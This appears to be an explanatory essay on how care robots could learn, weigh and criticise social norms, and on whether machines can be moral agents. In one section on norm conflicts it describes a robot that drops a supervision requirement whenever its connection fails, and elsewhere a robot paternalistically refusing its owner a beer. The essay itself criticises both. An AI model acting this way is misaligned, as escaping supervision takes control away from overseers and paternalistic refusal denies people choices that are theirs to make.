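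The survey that designers carry out before a robot arrives would help detect this, because it records what people expected before the robot could influence them. Staff could repeat it every few months on the robot's floor and on a floor where the robot never works. If only the people on the robot's floor have stopped expecting a knock, the robot is the most likely reason.

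## Norms that conflict and norms that are wrong

A robot could learn every norm of a care home and still not know what to do, because some of the norms will conflict and some may be wrong.

### When good norms conflict

Some conflicts between norms are easy to settle. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a nurse robot that ignores a patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, describe a harder case, in which a robot looks after a largely immobile woman at home. It must keep her pain as low as possible, but it must also get a remote supervisor's permission before giving her any medicine. One morning she is in agony and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows to be harmless, but the connection to the supervisor is down.

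Standard logics of obligation handle such cases badly, because their rules of inference imply that once two duties conflict, everything is a duty, including throwing the pills out of the window. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict with the principle that nobody can have a duty they are unable to fulfil. The robot can't reach the supervisor, so it has no duty to obtain permission, and it could then drop the ban on giving medicine without permission. The last step is doubtful, because the robot is able to obey that ban. A robot that reasoned this way would escape supervision whenever its connection failed.

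Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let the robot break norms, but at a price. They write each norm as a statement about a sequence of events, using a logic that has terms such as "always" and "until". One of their norms is that the rooms are always clean, and another is that the robot doesn't talk to a person until that person has stopped talking. Each norm also has a weight. At every time step, the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and suspending it costs the norm's weight. The cost of a plan is

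violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t),

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later violations count a little less. The robot knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and it chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost.

They tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner that gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting people, 200 to avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 to not letting anyone get hurt. When the robot found a puddle that could damage it, it waited three steps for the water to evaporate, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 3. When it found broken glass and couldn't warn anyone, it vacuumed up the glass and accepted the damage, because 200 was much less than the penalty of 5,001 or more for leaving the glass. When it could warn the person in the next room, it interrupted their phone call and then left the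 glass on the floor forever. The penalty was about 104, of which 100 was for the floor staying dirty.

That last decision depends on γ. With a value of 0.99, the total penalty for breaking a norm forever is only 100 times the norm's weight. With 0.999 it would be 1,000 times, and the robot would have picked up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

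The same method can weigh privacy against calling for help. Suppose a care robot hears a thud in a bathroom. The resident inside has told it never to send anyone in. The robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she has fallen and hurt herself, and a nurse will look in after 30 minutes anyway. Each minute that she lies hurt costs 10, sending someone in without her consent costs W, and γ is 0.99 per minute. For simplicity, the nurse arrives as soon as the robot calls. The robot has three options:

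- It can say nothing, which costs 0.3 × 10 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁹) ≈ 78.
- It can call the nurse at once, which costs W.
- It can ask through the door whether she is all right, and call the nurse if there is no answer after a minute. If she is hurt, she can't answer. If she isn't, she answers nine times out of ten. This costs 0.3 × (10 + 0.99W) + 0.07 × 0.99W ≈ 3 + 0.37W.

| Weight of privacy (W) | Say nothing | Call at once | Ask first |
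|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78 | 50 | 21 |
| 100 | 78 | 100 | 40 |
| 300 | 78 | 300 | 113 |

Asking first is best until W reaches about 205, where one intrusion counts as much as about 20 minutes of lying injured. Above that, the robot should keep quiet even if she doesn't answer. Few people would value privacy that highly, and residents could at least discuss the weights in these terms. A survey of how strongly people demand each norm would not supply the weights. People agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon", but a designer can't work out from this how many frowned-upon acts equal a forbidden one.

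The method also becomes slow as norms are added. With 20 norms, there are more than a million combinations of keeping and suspending them at every step, so it needs a way to pick out the few that matter. A language model could help, though Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that such models lack people's ability to settle conflicts between norms by deliberating.

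### When members disagree

No single value of W suits every resident. One may want the robot to call a nurse at the slightest noise, while her neighbour would rather take the risk. Since the norm mainly protects the person in the bathroom, the robot can use a different W for each resident. Norms can also differ between roles, so the robot should store separate norms for nurses and visitors instead of averaging them.

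Shared spaces are more difficult. Suppose six residents want the news at seven and four want music. If the robot followed the majority every evening, the four would never get music, whereas taking turns in proportion would give them four evenings in ten. If the home has a residents' committee that can decide, the robot doesn't have to invent such a scheme. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, point out that people differ even within one culture, and that a robot has to know when to look for common ground and when to leave differences alone.

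Philosophers who study social robots have raised seven problems with making them follow norms: norm bias, paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and changes in norms that the robots cause.

Norm bias arises because people who list norms tend to forget that other groups have different ones. A team in western Europe might program a reception robot to ask visitors to uncover their faces, which would offend a woman who wears a niqab. A survey would prevent this only if women who wear niqabs took part.

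Experts risk paternalism when they choose norms for other people's own good. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* includes a robot that won't fetch its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. The refusal may well be good for the owner, but adults are normally entitled to make bad choices about their own lives. Whether to override a choice is harder to judge in a care home, where some residents have dementia and can't always understand what they are choosing.

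Letting users vote avoids this kind of paternalism but exposes minorities to the tyranny of the majority, which Alexis de Tocqueville described in 1835. A majority can also be badly wrong. White Americans supported racial segregation for much of the country's history. A robot that accurately learned the norms of a segregated lunch counter would have refused to serve Black customers, and by Malle's definition it would have learned a real norm.

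### When a norm has lost its support

Sometimes even the majority doesn't support the norm it follows. In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group privately dislike a norm but keep quiet because each thinks the others approve of it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among college students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking and thought few others did. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, some parents beat their children mainly because they fear that other parents will think them weak or uncaring if they don't.

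Suppose 20 caregivers wake every resident at six. Fourteen of them would rather let people sleep, but each believes the others insist on the early start. The robot sees all 20 follow the practice and scold anyone who is late. It correctly concludes that there is a norm and starts switching on the lights at six, which gives the caregivers another reason to think the others approve.

This is probably the most serious of the seven problems for a robot that learns by watching, because watching more carefully would not help. Asking openly may not help either, since people who hide their opinion from colleagues may also hide it from a robot. Caregivers could instead say in an anonymous questionnaire whether they approve of the early start and how many colleagues they think approve. If six approve and the average guess is 16, the staff should hear about the difference before the robot learns anything.

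People may also keep following a norm after openly rejecting it. The sociologist Allan Johnson calls such norms paths of least resistance, because leaving them takes effort. A home's staff might sincerely believe in equality but still listen less carefully to female managers, or suggest a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female voice for one that comforts people. A robot that learned from their conduct would strengthen the habits they want to lose.

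Norms can go out of date quickly, as the handshake did when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The first person to stop following a norm looks like someone breaking it, so a robot that adapts too fast mistakes one person's rudeness for a new custom. But if it adapts too slowly, it keeps following a norm that people are abandoning and makes that norm seem more widely accepted than it is.

Robots may also change norms that people would have preferred to keep. Some regular users of voice assistants become curter with other people. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that talking robots have an unusual influence on human morality because people naturally see them as moral agents. In a care home, staff might gradually come to think that a resident who chats with the robot has had enough company for the day.

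### Fixed limits, reasons and deference

A designer could build in some limits that learning cannot change, as in the hybrid approach to teaching. A very high weight is not such a limit. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, the robot would accept a one-in-400 chance of injuring somebody to avoid giving up cleaning for good, because 40,000/400 = 100. An absolute limit on risking injury would rule this out, but it would also stop the robot from helping a resident out of bed, which always carries some risk. Absolute limits work better when they forbid particular acts, such as hitting.

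Even these limits may need exceptions. Scheutz and Malle gave their robot software a list of forbidden actions. If a plan contains one of them, the program first looks for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, a separate moral reasoner checks whether not acting would be worse, and the program drops the plan unless the reasoner approves an exception. This could help the woman in pain, but the limit then depends on how well the reasoner judges exceptions.

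Fixed limits also cover only the wrongs the designers recognise. They would protect residents from a home whose norms were worse than the designers' own, but the designers of a robot for a segregated town might well have built segregation into the limits.

The robot could also learn people's reasons for their conduct. If the caregivers say that residents like getting up at six, the robot can ask the residents. If the caregivers say only that they have always done it this way, that is a weak reason to interrupt somebody's sleep. A norm can still be useful when nobody can give a reason for it, as the ash in the maize pot showed. People can also give many reasons for a bad norm, as the defenders of segregation did. Reasons help most when they include a factual claim that somebody can check.

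The robot could also defer to people whenever it has doubts. Asking a manager works when one employee behaves badly without the manager's knowledge, but not when the manager shares the bad norm or, as in the painkiller case, when nobody answers. The robot also has to choose whom to ask, which brings back the question of whose norms count. It would do best to start with the people a norm burdens. For example, a tired resident is a better source on the early start than the manager who wrote the schedule.

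### Whether a learner can criticise its community

All of these safeguards rely on a person noticing that a norm is wrong. A robot that learned only what its community follows and demands would have no basis for noticing this. But the philosopher Peter Railton argues in *Moral Learning* (2017) that people also learn from ordinary experience of how actions help and harm others, which can make a learner partly independent of local norms.

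One of his examples is "independent vegetarians", children who refuse meat from about the age of six although their families eat it. They cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. The example shows that a young learner can take a reason seriously even when nearly everybody at home acts against it. The children may have got the idea from friends or television, though, so it doesn't show that children can invent a moral norm.

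Railton also recognises that biased experience produces bias. Children's implicit biases are not fully established until about the age of six. These biases tend to favour higher-status groups, even among children who belong to a stigmatised group. New experience can weaken them. As more gay people lived openly, others realised they already had gay colleagues and friends, and attitudes changed quickly. A robot that spent all its time with the staff would probably learn the staff's view of the residents.

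A robot could most easily start identifying wrong norms by checking them against the community's own principles. Suppose everyone in a care home mocks one resident with dementia. The robot has learned that mocking any other resident is forbidden, and that people justify the ban by saying mockery hurts. It also sees her leave for her room after each joke. It can notice that the home treats similar cases differently without having a complete moral theory. But mocking everyone would be just as consistent, so the robot also needs some concern for harm, which its designers or its training must supply. It might also be mistaken about why she leaves.

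Such mistakes are one reason to worry about machines that try to reform norms. A robot doesn't have to live with the consequences of a failed reform, and its manufacturer could use it to spread the company's own values. But a robot that never objects also has an influence, like the one that switches on the lights at six. It therefore seems reasonable to let a robot refuse to join in the mocking and tell someone what it has seen, but not to let it secretly work against the home's rules. That way, people could still correct the robot if it had misunderstood the joke.

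### When somebody else breaks a norm

A robot will also see people break norms that deserve support. If it says nothing, it may seem to approve, but a harsh rebuke for a small offence is itself rude.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. While one student was out of the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or with a rebuke. Participants found the rebuke about right for the wallet but much too harsh for the hint. There was weak evidence that the mild question was too soft for the wallet. Only the rebuke for the hint clearly made the robot less likeable, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the gentle side. In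 this experiment, the robot's reply had no meaningful effect on how permissible people thought the request was, which eases the worry that a gentle reply makes a serious offence seem acceptable.

A robot's wording also affects how effective its reply seems. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, had 200 people watch a robot respond to requests that ranged from tampering with a payment code to playing a prank. Blunt replies and polite, formal ones scored about 5.2 and 5.1 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 4.6 for chummy replies and 4.1 for vague hints. The researchers expected the most suitable style to depend on how serious the offence was, but they did not find this, perhaps because their four offences were too similar. They still recommend that robots always speak directly and adjust their harshness to the offence.

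Wen and Williams tried to turn proportion into a formula. Let S be how serious the offence really is, Sᵢ how serious observer i thinks it is, and C how serious the robot's response makes it sound. Let Iᵢ be how much the offender cares about observer i's opinion, and F how much the response threatens the offender's public image. The value of responding is then

Σ (|S − Sᵢ| − |S − C|) − Σ Iᵢ × F,

where both sums include the offender as an observer. The first sum measures how far the response corrects people's views, and the second measures the embarrassment.

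Suppose a caregiver makes a joke about a resident's incontinence. The joke's real seriousness is 7, but everyone present puts it at 3. A rebuke conveys the full 7, F is 3 and every Iᵢ is 1. Each observer adds (7 − 3) − 3 = 1, so the rebuke is worth 1 in private and 10 in front of nine onlookers. If all observers are alike, then under the formula any rebuke worth giving in private is worth even more in public.

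Wen and Williams call their model naive and list several things it omits. The resident may not want a robot to speak for her, and embarrassment probably doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the audience. Some shame may also do the offender good, but a robot that gave this too much weight might look for opportunities to shame people. With the joke, the robot would probably do better to speak to the caregiver quietly afterwards.

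A robot can often soften its refusal of a bad request by offering an alternative. In one scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it, and the robot can refuse but offer to fetch a dolly. Such an offer doesn't help when the robot sees a caregiver slap a resident. The robot could object, but it may have little authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites earlier work by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot.

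The robot could also report the slap, but a machine that reports people can easily end up spying on them. About 20 participants in Mott and colleagues' experiment asked, unprompted, what data the robot collected or who would receive it. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) discuss a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. They favour very strong privacy protection in the home, and treat any report about the people a machine serves as an exception to confidentiality that needs its own justification.

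They more readily allow reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the machine. Such a report must contain a serious allegation that fits the evidence and go through an authorised channel. The machine first uses the organisation's own complaints procedure. It may turn to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter is urgent or the internal procedure has failed. Under these rules, a robot that saw the slap would normally tell the home's manager first. If the manager thought slapping residents was normal and did nothing, the robot could report it to somebody outside the home.

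## Whether acting morally requires a humanlike mind

A robot that reports a caregiver for slapping a resident may have misunderstood what it saw, such as the caregiver grabbing a resident who was about to fall. If the care home suspends her, she will want to know who is to blame. It could be someone such as the manufacturer or the manager who believed the report, or it could be the robot itself. Blaming the robot makes sense only if it is a moral agent. Some philosophers think a machine could be one, while others think moral agency requires a mind much more like a person's.

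People who call a humanlike mind necessary may mean quite different things by it. They may mean that a robot needs some human ability

- to behave acceptably;
- to learn norms as fast and as broadly as people do;
- to be responsible for what it does.

Behaving acceptably, learning to do so, and being to blame for harm can require different mental abilities. For example, a robot that changes dressings can behave acceptably without feeling pain if it knows which movements hurt and stops when a resident winces. It may learn more slowly, though. Anyone who has had a plaster pulled off can guess that strong tape will hurt an old man's thin skin, while the robot might have to learn about each kind of tape separately. If it carelessly tears his skin, some philosophers would say that it can't be to blame, however gentle it usually is, because a robot that can't feel pain doesn't understand what it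 has done to him.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, calls machines "functionally moral systems" if they fall short of full moral agency but can still do the right thing within limits. He points out that critics of moral machines often don't say clearly whether they think these systems are impossible too.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, take the most permissive view. They argue for a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility. They define an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. In one of their examples, a human and a machine work in a hospital.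 One kills a patient and the other cures her, but an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell which is the machine. Floridi and Sanders therefore count both as moral agents.

"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" argues that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer takes into account. Its example is a device made of matchboxes and beads that plays noughts and crosses. After each game, the operator adds beads for moves that led to a win or a draw and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. Somebody who only watches many games sees the device learn, so at that level it is an agent. It isn't one at the level of somebody who also knows about the beads, because that person sees only a fixed procedure for refilling boxes.

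*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that a designer can see a difference between people and machines that a user can't. A machine controlled by a table that nothing can modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. By this standard, a robot that runs on a language model with fixed weights would probably not be a moral agent, even though its engineers can't foresee much of what it will do.

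Floridi and Sanders judge an agent by a threshold. People decide which features of its conduct to measure and how much deviation to tolerate, and the agent is good if all its actions stay within the limit. A care home could already apply this, for instance by letting a robot deliver medicine up to ten minutes late. People don't need to punish a machine that exceeds the limit, because they can modify, disconnect or delete it. But a threshold measures only whether an agent behaves as a norm requires, not whether it does so because of the norm.

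Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that a tornado also acts without human help, yet nobody thinks it is an agent. The comparison is a little unfair because a tornado doesn't learn. Her more important objection is that calling something a moral agent already means that it can be held responsible. Floridi and Sanders answer this kind of objection with search-and-rescue dogs, which do good without being responsible for it, and with small children, whose parents judge their actions long before they can fairly be blamed. These examples show that people evaluate conduct without assigning responsibility, but not that "moral agent" is the right name for whoever did it. Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts that make a moral difference "moral factors", which keeps most of what is useful in Floridi and Sanders's proposal without suggesting that an artefact such as a spam filter can be blamed.

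The philosopher James Moor puts machines on a scale instead of drawing a single line. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes the following:

| Kind of agent | What makes it one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safeguards into it | A cash machine that limits daily withdrawals |
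| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical considerations and works out what to do when they conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It can also make ethical judgements as people do, with consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about things) and free will | A normal adult |

Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, which are sophisticated enough to be useful and might be possible to build. A care robot with a lock on its medicine drawer would be an implicit ethical agent, while one that weighs a resident's privacy against the risk that she has fallen is closer to an explicit one.

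Moor compares ethics with chess to argue that such a robot wouldn't need consciousness or free will. A chess program has neither, but it plays well because it gets the right information and processes it well. He thinks a robot could similarly make up for a lack of empathy with a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them, which would let it infer what a resident feels without sharing the feeling.

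The comparison with chess works fairly well for acceptable behaviour. It is less convincing for responsibility. The result of a chess game doesn't depend on what went on inside the players, but people care whether someone hurt them on purpose or is sincerely sorry. Moor hardly disputes this. He would hold an explicit ethical agent responsible only in the sense that it caused the harm, and would repair or reprogram it.

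Moor also proposes testing a robot's competence in an area by its justifications for its decisions. If they are at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, people have evidence that the robot is competent in that area. This was sensible in 2009, when machines could produce few persuasive justifications. Language models now produce them easily, even when the justification doesn't fit the choice, so persuasiveness is now weaker evidence. Moor adds that competence isn't always enough. A resident may prefer to choose her own dinner even if a robot is perfectly able to choose it for her.

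### Human judgement as the model

In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) argue that an explicit ethical agent should reason more like people do. A machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts such as free will, personhood and moral agency, but philosophers have no generally accepted account of any of them. They also don't expect anyone to build a machine that always does the right thing and can explain itself in terms people understand. Bello and Bringsjord therefore want to model the concepts that ordinary people use and the mental processes behind them.

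Their case study concerns people's intuitions about the self and about who caused what. They combined an existing computer model of mindreading, or theory of mind, with the psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant. They suspect that the two together explain much of the variation in people's answers. The results were preliminary, but the approach could be useful in a care home. A robot that understood blame as the residents do could explain why it reported one caregiver and not another, and could predict which of its own mistakes would upset them.

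A robot that copies human judgement also copies its faults. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, distinguish three things that "moral reasoning" can mean: reasoning as the correct ethical theory demands, deliberating impartially about everyone's interests, and using concepts such as fairness and blame as people actually use them. A faithful model of human judgement achieves only the third. Burr and Keeling mention that people feel moved to help someone suffering nearby but not someone on the other side of the world, a difference that the philosopher Peter Singer considers indefensible. A robot with the same tendency might neglect the resident at the far end of the corridor. Bello and Bringsjord's approach is therefore better suited to making a robot's moral judgements understandable than to making them correct.

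The case for humanlike abilities is stronger for learning. Burr and Keeling build on work by Brenden Lake and others, who compared people with the game-playing programs of the mid-2010s. Most people could play the video game *Frostbite* reasonably well within minutes, while even improved versions of the programs needed hundreds of hours. People could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. Lake and colleagues attribute these advantages to people's causal models and intuitive grasp of physics and psychology. If they are right, a robot without these abilities might eventually learn a home's norms but take far longer than a new employee. However, those programs are old, and a current language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that they lacked.

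None of these abilities is specifically moral. Railton argues that people learn right and wrong with the same abilities they use to learn about everything else. He starts from navigation research, which found that a rat builds a mental map of a maze as it explores. When the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze, including short cuts it has never taken. Railton thinks that people build similar models of the social world. They use causal simulation to predict what an action would lead to and empathic simulation to work out what it would be like for someone else. This gives them a view of the action's value that doesn't depend on their own position.

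To avoid presupposing a moral theory, Railton looks for features that moral thinking has under nearly all such theories. It is impartial, general and consistent, doesn't rest on anybody's special authority, guides thought and action, and is concerned with harm and benefit. A robot that had learned "don't mock residents when the manager is in the room" would lack several of these features. One that had learned not to mock anybody because it hurts them would do much better, even if it knew no ethical theory.

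The main rival to this account is the theory that people are born with a moral grammar. John Mikhail and Marc Hauser developed the idea by analogy with Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Children come to speak grammatically after hearing a limited number of sentences, and few speakers can state the rules they follow. Similarly, people distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, although few were taught to and many can't explain their judgments. Supporters conclude that some moral principles must be innate.

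Railton replies to this type of argument that an innate faculty would depend on other abilities. To use a language faculty, an infant must already pick out speech from other sounds, divide it into units and recognise what adults intend, all of which it learns with little instruction. A child with an innate rule against using people as means would likewise first have to recognise people, plans and harms. If general learning can achieve that much, it might also achieve what the innate faculty was supposed to do. This is a good reason not to assume a moral faculty, but it doesn't rule one out, because a learner could need both general learning and an innate faculty.

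Language models reproduce many human moral judgements without having inherited a moral faculty. This doesn't settle whether children inherit one, because the models have read vastly more than any child hears, including countless explicit verdicts. The argument for moral grammar is that children learn to make moral judgements from very little evidence. If it is correct, a robot might need far more examples than a child, unless its designers built in some moral principles. Either way, it might still learn to behave acceptably.

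### Whether responsibility requires feeling

Railton's empathic simulation involves experience, which may be hard to give to a machine. He follows David Hume, who held that sympathy lets people experience something of another person's situation, and that this experience makes the other person's suffering matter to them. A robot could predict that a resident will be in pain without experiencing anything. Véliz thinks such a robot could never be a moral agent.

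Véliz's argument uses an imaginary creature, the moral zombie, that behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing. It gives to charity, insults its neighbours and apologises to them. Véliz concludes that such a creature couldn't be morally responsible. To respond to a moral reason, one has to understand why it matters, and she thinks this takes some experience of pleasure and pain. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie may step aside, but it doesn't understand what she is complaining about. For a machine without feelings, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number showing how much each one counts.

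Véliz also makes claims about what existing algorithms can't do. She says that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its work, that a program that steers poor people towards worthless college degrees can't resign, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Some of these claims are now less convincing, since language models often change their position when somebody argues with them and refuse some tasks on moral grounds. Véliz could answer that training has merely made them respond to arguments in this way. But her case would then rest on machines' lack of feeling rather than on anything they visibly fail to do.

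Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the most thorough reply. She considers four abilities that a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She argues that a being could have enough of each ability without consciousness.

For action, she points out that beliefs and intentions often don't feel like anything. Someone can take her passport to Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country, without that belief feeling like anything. For concepts, she compares pain with colour. A blind person can know what red is, what it looks like to others and how it affects them. A being that has never felt pain could likewise know that people want to avoid it, what causes it and why causing it is wrong. People already use the concept from the outside when they think about somebody else's pain.

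On Semler's account, a being responds to moral reasons if it notices what is morally relevant, treats it as a reason for or against an action, and would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. She takes understanding to consist of abilities such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and applying it to a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. People also understand wrongs they haven't experienced. For example, they can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain.

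Véliz has an answer to the octopus example. She requires people to have felt only some pain, not every kind, and everyone who worries about octopuses has. Semler replies that this minimal experience can't explain much. Someone who has sometimes been sad doesn't understand depression as a result, and would annoy a depressed friend by claiming to. If people understand distant suffering mainly through what they learn about it, it is unclear why that learning would be worthless without a first experience of pain. Semler admits that her position is partly speculative, because no being is known to have moral understanding without consciousness. Her claim to have shifted the burden of proof seems fair.

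The two also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows Hume in holding that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act morally, so a being without feelings would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Semler uses a modern theory, also called Humean, that defines a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action. On that theory, a robot that reliably works towards the residents' welfare wants them to be well, whether or not it feels anything. This answers the objection that such a robot couldn't be motivated, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks caring about a person takes more than reliably working for her benefit.

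Véliz also makes the practical argument that if people blame machines, the companies that design and sell them will escape blame and grow careless. This is a serious worry, but the belief that machines can be responsible could have these harmful effects and still be true. The argument also doesn't account for shared responsibility. A hospital, for example, is still to blame for its own negligence even though the surgeon it hired is a moral agent.

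In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that trying to build ethics into machines misunderstands what ethics is. His objection is about the nature of ethics more than machines' lack of feeling. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, which others cannot solve for her. The force of moral advice also depends partly on the adviser's own life. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home may listen to a friend who has been through the same thing, but the same words from a machine could sound hollow.

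This describes something a robot would lack. But much of the moral conduct a care home needs is less personal. Whoever is on duty should knock, tell the truth about the medicine and leave other people's money alone, and a resident can benefit from this whatever the carer's life history. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against machines as moral advisers, and gives much less reason to think they couldn't behave acceptably.

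Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, let alone moral agency, because they pursue objectives that others have set and can't critically reflect on them, but leave open whether future systems could be moral agents.

### What evidence could settle

Researchers can help establish whether an ability is necessary for acceptable behaviour or for fast learning by removing it from a robot and measuring the loss. Suppose the robot that changes dressings has a component that predicts how much each movement will hurt. The robot needs 40 corrections before residents stop complaining if it has the component and 400 if it doesn't, but it ends up equally gentle either way. The component would then be important for learning quickly but unnecessary for behaving acceptably in the end.

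Removing an ability from one robot can't prove that every design needs it. The robot's other parts developed alongside the missing component, and a robot built without that component from the start might learn faster. A single robot that manages without the ability is enough to prove that it isn't necessary.

Another kind of evidence comes from people who lack a particular ability. Semler reviews a dispute about whether moral agents need empathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that they don't, because autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate about morality. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing two kinds of empathy, representing what others think and feel and sharing their feelings. On her account, autistic people have trouble with the first but not the second, while psychopaths show the opposite pattern, so moral agents need the second kind. Semler objects that psychopaths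 also have other problems in governing their own conduct, which might explain the moral difference between the two groups. Such comparisons are always hard to interpret, because people who lack one ability usually differ in other ways too and have had a lifetime to learn to compensate.

Everyone in these comparisons has some feelings, so the comparisons can't show what a being with none could do. A machine might show this, but even a perfect record wouldn't settle whether it was responsible for its actions. Suppose a robot without feelings behaves well for ten years and learns each new home's norms within a week, then ignores a warning and injures someone. Semler could hold it responsible because it understood the warning and the reasons to heed it. Véliz would say it was never responsible for anything, even if she accepted every measurement of it. They disagree about what responsibility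 requires, and more data about the robot's conduct wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### How people blame robots

People already blame machines, although philosophers haven't agreed on whether machines can deserve blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans to judge "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one version of the story, in which Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and the season was either dry, which led many people to fall ill, or so rainy that nobody did.

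Participants' judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They considered the action about equally wrong whoever had done it, so they seem to hold robots and people to the same standard. They were also about as willing to say that the robot knew what it was doing as to say this of a person. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings, such as "had information" about the pollution, participants didn't prefer these for the robot. They blamed the company as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

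The outcome had a surprising effect. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot clearly less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than a robot whose pollution had harmed nobody, although this difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once somebody is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people criticise robots freely as long as little is at stake. A care robot that learned from blame could then learn the wrong lesson, because residents might scold it for nearly spilling soup but blame the manager if somebody was burned.

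Other experiments have had different results. Malle, Magar and Scheutz found in 2019 that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, possibly because they didn't accept the same justifications from a robot. How much people blame a robot probably depends on the story, and Stuart and Kneer used only one.

None of this shows that robots deserve blame. Participants blamed the company as they would a person, even though it has no feelings of its own. People who think machines can be responsible could cite this as a precedent, but a company has members who feel things and can answer for what it did. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and nobody can answer for it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the matter think a human being must always bear the responsibility. That view creates a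 second danger, that people will blame whoever was nearest, such as a night nurse who had no control over the robot.

### Whether to build moral machines at all

Even if a machine could reason morally, it might be better not to build one. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins rejected six reasons that researchers give for building artificial moral agents. The reasons were that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public needs to be able to trust machines, that they would prevent immoral use, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would help people understand morality.

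Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Corti, one of their examples, advises a human on whether a caller may be having a heart attack. A life may depend on the advice, but the human makes the decision. In a care home, too, a robot could carry trays and fetch nurses while the staff made every decision requiring moral judgement.

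Eight researchers and commentators replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They agree on little except that research on artificial moral agents is worthwhile. Ben Byford argues that people can't always stay in charge, because some machines, such as self-driving cars, have to act faster than a person can take over. Alan Winfield wants to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour but doubts that using such machines in the real world would be wise.

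Adam Poulsen argues that robots in care homes should make some moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had compared care robots with therapy dogs, which do good without any ethical reasoning. Poulsen answers that a dog that understood each resident's values would be even better, since it could notice, for example, that somebody needed company. He would let a care robot make moral decisions only in situations its designers had defined in advance. He would not let a surgical robot make them at all, because departing from its task for ethical reasons could injure the patient. His proposal suits many of the small decisions in a care home, such as whether to stay and talk. It is less helpful in situations the designers didn't foresee, such as a caregiver grabbing a falling resident in a way that looks like a slap.

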